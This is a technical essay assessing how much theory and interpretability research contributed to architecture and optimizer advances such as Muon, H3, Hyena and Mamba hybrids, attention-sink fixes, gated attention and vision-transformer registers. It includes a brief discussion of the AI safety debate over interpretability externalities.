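The steepest-descent interpretation identifies the best step for a given measure of size, but it does not explain why the spectral norm should be the right measure for training a transformer. The details of the geometry also seem to matter less than the theory suggests. Khona and colleagues found that exact orthogonalization gave only slightly lower losses than the Newton–Schulz approximation. Other researchers replaced the singular values with random noise and still matched Muon's performance.

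*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) calls Muon's theoretical basis largely obscure and proposes a more specific explanation, that Muon helps with rare facts. In a simplified model, gradient descent learns common associations long before rare ones, whereas Muon learns them at similar speeds. The two-by-two example shows how this could happen, if the weak direction carries the rare information. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay also limits the weights. Each update adds at most $\eta$ to a matrix's spectral norm, and weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of it, so the norm cannot settle above $1/\lambda$. Both explanations came after Muon was already working, so neither can be credited with its success.

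But a theory can contribute to a method without fully explaining its performance. Bernstein and Newhouse's analysis of Shampoo gave Jordan a promising update rule and a fast way to compute it, and experiments then turned these into a working optimizer. For Hyperball, theorists needed to know only what weight decay does to a normalized network, which several groups had worked out between 2017 and 2024. They did not need to know why Muon beats AdamW. The objection does hold for choosing between optimizers, where developers still need well-tuned comparisons.

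Both gains pass the test of timing, since the relevant theory came first. It is harder to judge whether they would have happened without it. Trial and error alone might have taken a long time to reach Muon. A large automated search for new optimizers produced Lion in 2023, which treats each weight separately and did little better than a well-tuned AdamW. But orthogonalized updates failed in 2022, which shows that the idea was not enough without Jordan's experiments. Muon therefore owes something to both theory and experiments, and probably more to the experiments. Hyperball owes more to theory, but someone would probably have found a similar method within a year or two anyway, because designers of image generators and of the transformer variant nGPT had kept the lengths of weights constant before 2026.

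Developers have trained large models with Muon, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, but no comparison that tuned both optimizers thoroughly goes beyond about a billion parameters. At that size, Muon's compute-equivalent gain is about 1.1, or 1.2 to 1.3 with Hyperball, before accounting for its slower steps. Both gains are well below the factor of about 2 that DeepMind gained by splitting compute better between model size and data.

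Both methods draw on knowledge of gradients, singular values and the lengths of matrices. Jordan's team found that Muon works better when it treats the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer separately, but that depends on the architecture, which developers specify themselves, and did not require knowing what any attention head had learned to do.

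## Induction heads and the recurrent architectures built to match them

muP, scaling laws and Muon all came from knowledge of training. The best-known candidate for a capability gain from knowledge of a circuit involves induction heads. After interpretability researchers described how these heads work, designers of recurrent networks used tasks modeled on them to find out why their own networks lagged behind transformers. Some of the strongest open models now mix recurrent layers with attention, but people disagree about how much those models owe to the circuit.

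### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

Suppose a transformer has read the tokens "Ada Byron wrote Ada". An induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Byron" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. This mechanism takes two attention heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends at each position to the token just before it and adds a record of that token to the current position's list of numbers.

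| Position | Token | Record added by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none |
| 2 | Byron | comes after "Ada" |
| 3 | wrote | comes after "Byron" |
| 4 | Ada | comes after "wrote" |

The second is the induction head. An attention head copies a third list, the value, from wherever its query matches a key. Here the query at position 4 encodes "Ada" and the keys encode the records in the last column. They match at position 2, so the head copies "Byron" from there and raises the probability that it comes next.

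A single layer cannot do this. A head in the first layer computes each key from one token alone, so its key for "Byron" contains nothing about "Ada".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

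### Evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 as induction heads formed, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was much the same in small and large models. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

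To change when the heads form, the researchers mixed each key with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, the key for "Byron" already contains information about "Ada", so the previous-token head is unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models started to do so earlier in training.

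The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in each of which the researchers switched off one attention head in a trained model. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, induction heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they accounted for most in-context learning was weaker.

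Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the largest models, because the compute for a full set grows faster than the model does, so they offer examples instead. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head helped translate between English, French and German. Another sorted lines of text by their pattern, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. The examples make it plausible that induction heads do much more than literal copying in large models, but a few heads on a few tasks are not enough to show that such heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

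### H3: a shift and two multiplications

Attention compares each token with every earlier one. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and a model that is generating text has to store keys and values for all of it. Recurrent networks avoid both problems by compressing what they have read into a memory of fixed size, called the state. State-space models are a modern version:

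$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i, \qquad y_i = C\,x_i + D\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $x_i$ is the state and $y_i$ is the output. Training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, which are the same for every token. This makes the models fast to train, because the whole computation reduces to a convolution, a weighted sum of earlier inputs where each weight depends only on how far back the input is.

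In 2022 these models did well on audio but poorly on text. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues as the inspiration. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads letter-number pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters, and has to give the number paired with it.

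Existing state-space models failed the first task and were unreliable on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens in different places. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both. Like attention, it computes three signals $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the input, and then combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

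where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The shift part delays its input, so information about one token is available at the next. The diagonal part can retain information over the whole sequence. The table follows one unit of an H3 layer that handles the letter "a", in a simplified form of the construction Fu and colleagues give.

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (1 if the token is "a") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
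| $K$ after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $V$ (the number, if any) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shifted $K$ times $V$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $Q$ (1 if the token is "a") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shift does the job of the previous-token head, and the last multiplication outputs the stored number when "a" appears again. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch a two-layer attention model based on Olsson and colleagues' circuit, and note that its first layer approximates a shift. The shift also closely resembles smeared keys, which mix each key with the previous one. The two multiplications, however, came from linear attention, an older approximation to attention.

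The next table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Induction (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
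| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state-space models and the transformer. A hybrid with ten H3 layers and two attention layers beat the transformer by one point of perplexity (lower is better). Fu and colleagues then trained larger hybrids, the largest of which had 2.7 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

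But the hybrid result is weak evidence for H3 itself. Gated State Spaces did worst on both tasks, yet with two attention layers it also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 perplexity points of the H3 hybrid, a difference in loss of 0.01. Once a model has a little attention, the other layers' ability to recall apparently matters much less. The tasks also predicted performance on real text imperfectly, since Gated State Spaces scored lower than S4D on both but had better perplexity.

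### Hyena, and why passing the tests was not enough

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalized H3 by alternating long convolutions with multiplications any number of times. They also made the tests harder by varying the number of possible tokens and the sequence length, since a network that can recall a pair from a short sequence with ten possible tokens may fail when either increases. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

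With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena used 18% less compute than a GPT-style transformer and reached a perplexity of 9.2, compared with the transformer's 9.1. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 if one ignores the small difference in perplexity. At 125 million parameters, Hyena used almost as much compute as the transformer. The reduction comes entirely from skipping the comparisons between tokens, so it depends on the length of the text and the width of the model. Hyena was also slower than optimized attention on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens, because convolutions use the chips less efficiently.

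*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), a more careful comparison, soon found that attention was still well ahead. The researchers trained 17 models of five types on the same data, with a stronger transformer as the baseline. The best attention-free models trailed it by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. To locate the gap, the researchers singled out tokens that complete a pair of words the text has already used, such as "Rice" in the second appearance of "Tim Rice", and left out pairs so common in the training data that a model could have memorized them. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

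This was puzzling because H3 and Hyena had passed the associative recall test almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues traced the contradiction to the test, which had a single question at a fixed place and usually fewer than 50 possible tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. They proposed a harder version, with 8,192 possible tokens, in which the model reads several pairs and then has to complete several of them in turn. A two-layer transformer with a width of 64 solved it at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and similar models scored above 90% only when their width was at least equal to the sequence length.

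A convolution applies the same weights whatever the text contains. To recall "Rice" after "Tim", the model has to look back to where "Tim" last appeared, which might be 9 tokens ago in one text and 400 in another. Attention works out this distance from the tokens themselves, but a convolution needs enough capacity to cover every possible distance in advance.

Arora and colleagues tested this explanation by adding attention to three layers of a simple convolutional model with about 360 million parameters. When those layers applied attention only to tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, perplexity fell from 11.0 to 9.5, nearly matching the transformer's 9.4. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens made the model worse. When the layers applied attention to every token, perplexity fell to 8.6, and the model still used 18% less compute than the transformer. A few attention layers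 can therefore handle recall for the whole network, which explains the H3 hybrid's success rather well.

### Mamba and screening with small tasks

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, attacked the same weakness by letting the recurrent layer's behavior depend on its input. In the simplest case, their layer updates its state by

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

where the gate $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is computed from the current token $x_t$. Suppose the state holds the value 5 and an irrelevant token with the value 9 arrives. With a gate of 0.01, the state becomes 5.04 and the memory survives. With a gate near 1, the new token replaces it.

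Gu and Dao motivated Mamba's design with the induction task and with selective copying, in which the model has to reproduce certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. The filler varies in length, so a network cannot succeed by counting steps. An older state-space layer called S4 scored 18.3% on selective copying. Placing it inside H3's multiplications raised the score to 57.0%, and making the layer selective, without those multiplications, raised it to 97.0%. On the induction task, they trained Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens, and it was still perfectly accurate on sequences of a million tokens. No other model they tested worked beyond twice its training length.

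That result is less impressive than it looks because the task has only 16 possible tokens and one thing to remember. Tests of this kind had made H3 and Hyena look better than they were. A fixed-size state can keep one fact for a million tokens, but it cannot hold an arbitrarily long text, so a model with such a state will fail to repeat a text word for word once the text is long enough.

Mamba nonetheless performed well on ordinary text. Up to about 1.3 billion parameters, its loss fell with compute as fast as a well-designed transformer's. A 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and reading tests. Pythia, an open transformer of the same size trained on the same data, averaged 59.1%, and a Pythia model more than twice as large averaged 61.7%. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

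By 2024, researchers were using such tasks to choose designs before training them at scale. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) built a set of small tests of abilities such as recall and compression. They described the tests as predictive of scaling laws and used them to identify new hybrids. Such tests let a designer reject a bad layer after training only a tiny network. But Arora and colleagues had shown that a layer can pass an easy version of a test and still fail on real text, so the tests are most useful for ruling designs out.

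### Recurrent layers in large released models

Purely recurrent models have not replaced transformers, but hybrids have reached large scale. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and the Falcon-H1 models, both from 2025, combine Mamba layers with attention. The largest example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Kimi's announcement, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, a context of a million tokens and a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of an earlier model, Kimi Linear. K3 also keeps layers of full attention in a compressed form.

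Kimi Delta Attention is a kind of linear attention. It stores associations between keys and values in a fixed-size matrix, and a query retrieves the value stored under a similar key, which is roughly associative recall. The "delta" refers to the rule for updating the matrix. Before storing a new value, the layer subtracts whatever the matrix already returns for that key, so the new value replaces the old one instead of mixing with it.

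K3's recurrent layers evidently did not prevent it from getting close to the frontier. *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, published in The Decoder, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points on its general index. The best models at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60 and 59.

It is harder to say how much they helped. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) cites Moonshot's claim that the new architecture gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, but that figure covers several changes. The same article mentions much weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics, and suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on the outputs of stronger models. If so, K3's scores partly reflect its training data rather than its architecture.

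K3's resemblance to earlier architectures does not establish that interpretability research influenced its design. Its recurrent layer belongs to the same family as H3 and Mamba and addresses the same weakness, but that family also has roots in linear attention and older recurrent networks. For H3 there is more direct evidence, because Fu and colleagues stated that the induction circuit had inspired their work.

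### The dispute over H3

H3 worried some people in AI safety because it seemed to show that research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable. The 2023 forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. It quoted the passage in which Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues, and a similar acknowledgment from the Hyena paper. The post said this type of design was unlikely to become the state of the art. But it argued that if understanding a circuit could inspire one new architecture, it could inspire more important ones later, so researchers should think harder about what they publish.

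Lawrence Chan replied that the paper should not change anyone's mind much, because no advance credited to interpretability was known to have lasted at scale. Chan saw this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more compute usually overtake designs that build in human insight.

Another commenter objected that interpretability had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment, so the same standard counts against its benefits. The commenter also thought that attempts to use circuit research for capabilities already outnumbered attempts to use it for safety. This is a fair objection to anyone who dismisses the risks of interpretability but takes its benefits for granted, though it does not bear on whether H3 was a lasting advance.

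H3 and Hyena layers did not catch on in large models, which fits Chan's prediction. But the broader design of many recurrent layers and a few attention layers has now scaled to trillions of parameters, further than either Chan or the post's author expected. Chan's reply is therefore outdated as evidence that nothing in this line of work survives scaling.

The bitter lesson has held up better. The recurrent layers that became widely used are flexible ones, such as Mamba's, which learn from training what to remember. The hybrid models keep some full attention layers, where a network can learn induction heads on its own.

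### How much credit the circuit deserves

Olsson and colleagues published their paper on induction heads in March 2022. Nine months later, Fu and colleagues published H3, and they say the earlier paper inspired their tasks.

The designers of these recurrent architectures may not have needed to know about the induction circuit. The induction task requires only the observation that transformers continue repeated patterns, which anyone can make by giving a model repeated text, without knowing that two heads in different layers produce the behavior. Associative recall is older than transformers. Fu and colleagues took the task from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and Arora and colleagues trace work on the ability back to 1969. Selective copying is also a variation on a standard test for recurrent networks.

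Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads gave designers a reason to believe that a toy task with a handful of letters mattered for language models in general, which was far from obvious. The circuit also suggested how to solve the task, by giving each position a record of the previous token and then looking for a match. H3's shift follows this method, and Mamba kept it as a short convolution. However, Gu and Dao describe the shift as a standard component that Fu and colleagues had presented in a new way, so designers might well have added one without knowing about the circuit.

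The step from H3 to Mamba drew even less on knowledge of the circuit. Gu and Dao point out that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of their selection mechanism. Other researchers had already tried limited forms of selection in state-space models, but most kept the matrices fixed because fast convolutions required it. Gu and Dao removed this obstacle with an algorithm that computes the recurrence in parallel and keeps the large state in the chip's fastest memory. Without this algorithm, which took knowledge of hardware to design, the right idea about recall would have been too slow to use.

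Designers could also have found the recall problem from losses alone. Arora and colleagues found it by comparing two models' predictions on different kinds of tokens, without examining the internals of either model. They already had recall in mind, but someone who listed the tokens on which attention had the largest advantage would probably have noticed all the repeated names. By contrast, researchers discover attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention despite carrying little information, by looking at what the heads do. Circuit research probably made H3 appear a year or so earlier, and may have had little effect on when Mamba or the later hybrids appeared.

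The gain attributable to the circuit is correspondingly small. Hyena's compute-equivalent gain was about 1.2, measured against a weaker transformer than the one Arora and colleagues later used. In hybrids, the form that lasted, replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 lowered the loss by 0.01. The main benefit of recurrent layers is that they generate text faster and handle longer texts, which a measure based on training compute leaves out. That benefit comes from their fixed-size state, an idea much older than research on circuits.

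Most of the knowledge behind these designs is neither theory of training nor knowledge of trained circuits. Recall tests measure only a model's answers, and choosing between a convolution and a gate is a matter of architecture. H3's shift is the strongest candidate for a design based on the internals of a trained network, because Fu and colleagues had a description of the circuit and built a layer that performs the same steps.

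## Faults found inside trained models and the repairs they led to

H3's designers tried to copy something that transformers do well. Other researchers have looked inside networks to explain something odd, then changed the design to remove it. The best-known cases are checkerboard patterns in generated images, attention sinks in language models, and a related oddity in vision models. Some of the repairs are now standard in very large models, so they are stronger candidates for a lasting gain than H3. However, it is debatable whether any of these repairs needed knowledge of a circuit.

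### Checkerboard patterns in generated images

Around 2015, many neural networks generated images with a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in areas of strong color. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced the pattern to the layers that enlarge the image.

These generators start with a small, coarse image and enlarge it in steps, usually with a layer called a deconvolution. The layer multiplies each value in the small image by a set of learned weights to produce a patch of the larger image, and adds the patches where they overlap. Suppose that, in one dimension, each patch is three positions wide and starts two positions after the previous one. If every input and every weight is one, the outputs are as follows.

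| Output position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| From input 2 | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| From input 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the edges, the totals alternate between one and two. In a two-dimensional image the factors multiply, so some pixels get four times as much paint as others. The paint is uneven whenever the width of the patch is not a multiple of the step.

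Networks rarely learned to avoid the pattern completely, although training could in principle cancel it. In the example, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would make every total away from the edges equal to one, but this restricts what the layer can do. Even with patches four positions wide, which overlap evenly, networks often learned weights that brought the pattern back.

Odena and colleagues instead enlarged the image by copying each value into neighboring positions, then applied an ordinary convolution. Every output in a flat area of the image is then the same weighted sum, whatever the weights. The checkerboards disappeared from two quite different kinds of image generator. Similar methods had already worked well for sharpening low-resolution images.

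In 2019 Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, called this the best candidate so far for a case where interpretability had improved capabilities. Olah added that it had less to do with improving a benchmark than with getting models to do what people intend.

It is a weak example of learning from a trained network, though. The pattern already appears in an untrained generator with random weights, so explaining it required only the sizes of the patches and steps. Interpretability may have helped indirectly. Computing gradients through a convolution involves a deconvolution, and researchers who used gradients to visualize features already knew that their images were full of similar noise.

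### Why dropping the first token breaks a language model

Attention sinks, by contrast, are something that training produces. An attention head gives each token it can see a score $a_j$, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

A head's attention weights always add up to one. The current token often has no earlier occurrence for an induction head to match, for example, but the head's weight still has to go somewhere. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that in most layers of Llama 2 and other models, much of the attention weight goes to the first token, and they called such tokens attention sinks. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Its identity hardly matters, since replacing the first four tokens with line breaks did little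 harm.

Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 10 and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 95.7% of the weight and the others share 4.3%. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), such a sink contributes nearly the same amount to the output whatever the text, so the head is in effect switched off. If the first token disappears, the other 1,000 share all of the weight. Each counts 23 times as much as before, and the head adds a large amount of irrelevant information to the output.

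The simplest way to stop a model's store of keys and values from growing is to use a sliding window, which discards the oldest entries. However, the model's performance collapses as soon as the first tokens are discarded. The table shows perplexity on long books when the store also keeps a few tokens from the beginning.

| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept | Eight kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
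| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping four tokens, but one was enough for every model except Llama 2. The damage from keeping none varied greatly between models, and Falcon got worse but did not fail completely.

### StreamingLLM and its speedup

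StreamingLLM permanently stores the first four tokens along with a window of recent ones. It also renumbers the stored tokens consecutively, so that tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8 take positions 0 to 6. This keeps positions within the range used in training. With these two changes and no retraining, models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens.

StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only alternative that Xiao and colleagues found to give acceptable quality. That alternative recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every new token, so that the oldest token in the window always acts as the first. Its computation per token grows with the square of the window's length, while StreamingLLM's grows linearly. The speedup would be much smaller against a method that did not recompute everything.

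StreamingLLM lets a model that stores 1,024 tokens generate text indefinitely, but it does not lengthen the model's memory, so the model cannot use what a user wrote 5,000 tokens ago. The method helps a model run steadily and efficiently, which a compute-equivalent gain does not measure. It was useful enough that Hugging Face and Nvidia added it to their software within a few months, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

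### A learned alternative to the sink

When the usual sink is out of reach, unused attention tends to go elsewhere. Some layers of Google's Gemma 4 see only a window of recent tokens, and a large image can push the text before it out of range. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that the image then took 51 to 60% of the attention from a question about it. When the researchers encoded the same images in fewer tokens, which brought the earlier text back into range, the share fell to between 14 and 19%. (Having fewer image tokens probably accounts for some of the drop.)

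Designers can give a model a dedicated attention sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters that had a special token at the start of every text. With only that token and the recent ones, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01. Without the special token, its perplexity was 1,235, so it had evidently learned to use that token as its only sink. Evan Miller had proposed a simpler change, adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax. In the same test, a model with this change still relied partly on other early tokens.

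The version that caught on makes the added term adjustable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned offset $b$ for each head, and cites both Miller's proposal and StreamingLLM:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

With an offset of $b = 10$, the head in the earlier example gives its 1,000 irrelevant tokens 4.3% of the weight, even without the first token. A relevant token with a score of 15 would get 99.3%. The offset is particularly useful in gpt-oss, where every other layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) finds that the smaller gpt-oss model puts 34 to 48% of its attention on the offset.

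The best evidence of a benefit comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi trained models with 32 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. Every layer in one model could attend to the whole text, while most layers in the others had an attention window of 128 tokens.

| Test | Whole text | Windows, no offset | Windows with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
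| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Windows alone lowered most of the scores, but adding the offset more than made up the loss. Xiaomi used the design in a model with 309 billion parameters, where the windows cut the memory and compute that attention needs on long texts almost sixfold. The offset made this saving possible without a loss of quality, and it adds one number per head. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same offset, which it calls a trick, in DeepSeek's model.

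The offset may not remove sinks entirely. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the offset lets a head contribute nothing but cannot supply the fixed contribution that a sink token does. The paper suggests that gpt-oss still uses its first token to supply that contribution.

### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team arrived at a different solution. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's list of numbers $X$:

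$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Training determines $W$, and $\sigma$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1. A gate near zero switches the head off, so the head no longer needs a sink to do that.

Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants. The table shows some of their results for a 15-billion-parameter model that uses 2.5 billion parameters per token and was trained on 400 billion tokens.

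| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% |
| No gate, 16 extra heads | 5.953 | 58.5 | |
| Separate gate for each number in a head's output | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3% |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1% |
| Gates on the values instead of the output | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7% |

The best gate lowered the loss by about 0.045. Extra heads with the same number of added parameters helped much less, so the gain does not come from size. In a conventional model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered the loss by only 0.008 (perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130). The team narrowed other layers of this model to make room for the gate.

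Training also became more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model diverged without the gate and trained normally with it. The team thinks this is because the gate shrinks the largest activations, from about 1,050 to about 95 in the 15-billion-parameter model, which reduces rounding errors.

The most striking difference appeared when the models were extended to longer texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the models with and without the gate scored 79.8 and 79.5 at that length on RULER, a set of long-context tests. Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how they encode positions. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. The extension also lowered their scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.9 for the gated model and 37.9 for the ordinary one. The team suspects that sinks adapt badly to altered positions,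 but has no rigorous explanation.

The gates seem to lower the loss mostly for some reason other than removing the sink. Using the same gates for all heads left 30% of the attention on the first token and still gave 85% of the improvement in perplexity. The team's explanation is that a head multiplies its input by one matrix to get the values and by another to produce its output, and two matrix multiplications in a row can do no more than one. A gate between them lets the head compute functions that a single multiplication can't. Normalizing each head's output, which also separates the two multiplications, gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

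Gates do not always remove attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that a gate kept attention on the first token low throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model. But in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, a 124-million-parameter model with one type of gate had as large a sink as a model without a gate.

Developers have adopted gates anyway. Alibaba uses them in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, and Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* lists them in the attention layers of Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro.

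### Register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. Meta's DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabeled images, did well on most tasks but surprisingly badly with a method that locates objects from a model's internal features. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of DINOv2's tokens were roughly ten times as large as the rest. Most were in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbors.

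A probe correctly predicted a normal token's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier token's only 23% of the time. Yet a classifier given a single outlier token could identify the model of an aircraft in 79% of cases, compared with 17% for a normal token. These results suggest that DINOv2 had learned to overwrite uninformative patches with information about the whole image.

The repair was to add four blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use instead. The outliers disappeared, and the score for locating objects on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4. Image classification accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, and the OpenCLIP model became slightly worse at locating objects. Registers have still become common enough that *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four by default.

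*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a later repair, which finds the neurons that produce the large activations and moves their output to an extra token while the model runs. This needs no retraining, and one extra token works almost as well as several.

### Circuit research or ordinary debugging?

The work on sinks and registers can reasonably be called interpretability. The researchers formed hypotheses about what strange components of trained networks were doing and tested them with interventions, much as Sharkey and colleagues describe. From these hypotheses, they also correctly predicted that a model with a dedicated place for unused attention or global information would stop misusing ordinary tokens.

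Xiao's work could be called debugging, because nobody needed to know how the network produced the oddity. Engineers routinely inspect a program's intermediate values when it crashes, and Xiao began with a practical problem, having been asked as an intern to make a model handle longer conversations.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) later worked out the circuit behind a sink in GPT-2 small, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. The model marks each token's position by adding a learned list of 768 numbers. An early feed-forward layer turns the mark for the first position into a list with three very large entries. Later heads add a constant to all their queries, and this constant matches the keys that those three entries produce, so every token gives the first position a high score.

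Their interventions support this account. On average, the first position received 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a text. Erasing the first token's identity made no difference, but giving it the second position's mark cut its share to 2%. Computing the keys without the three large entries reduced the share to 37%, while leaving out three random entries had no effect.

Other models have sinks without these parts. Some have no constant in their queries, and some have no positional encoding at all, so their sinks must come from different circuits. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a fix aimed at one component may fail in another architecture. The learned offset avoids this problem because it changes the softmax, which creates the need for a sink by forcing heads to put unused attention somewhere. That general observation was more useful for designing the offset than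 detailed knowledge of the GPT-2 circuit would have been.

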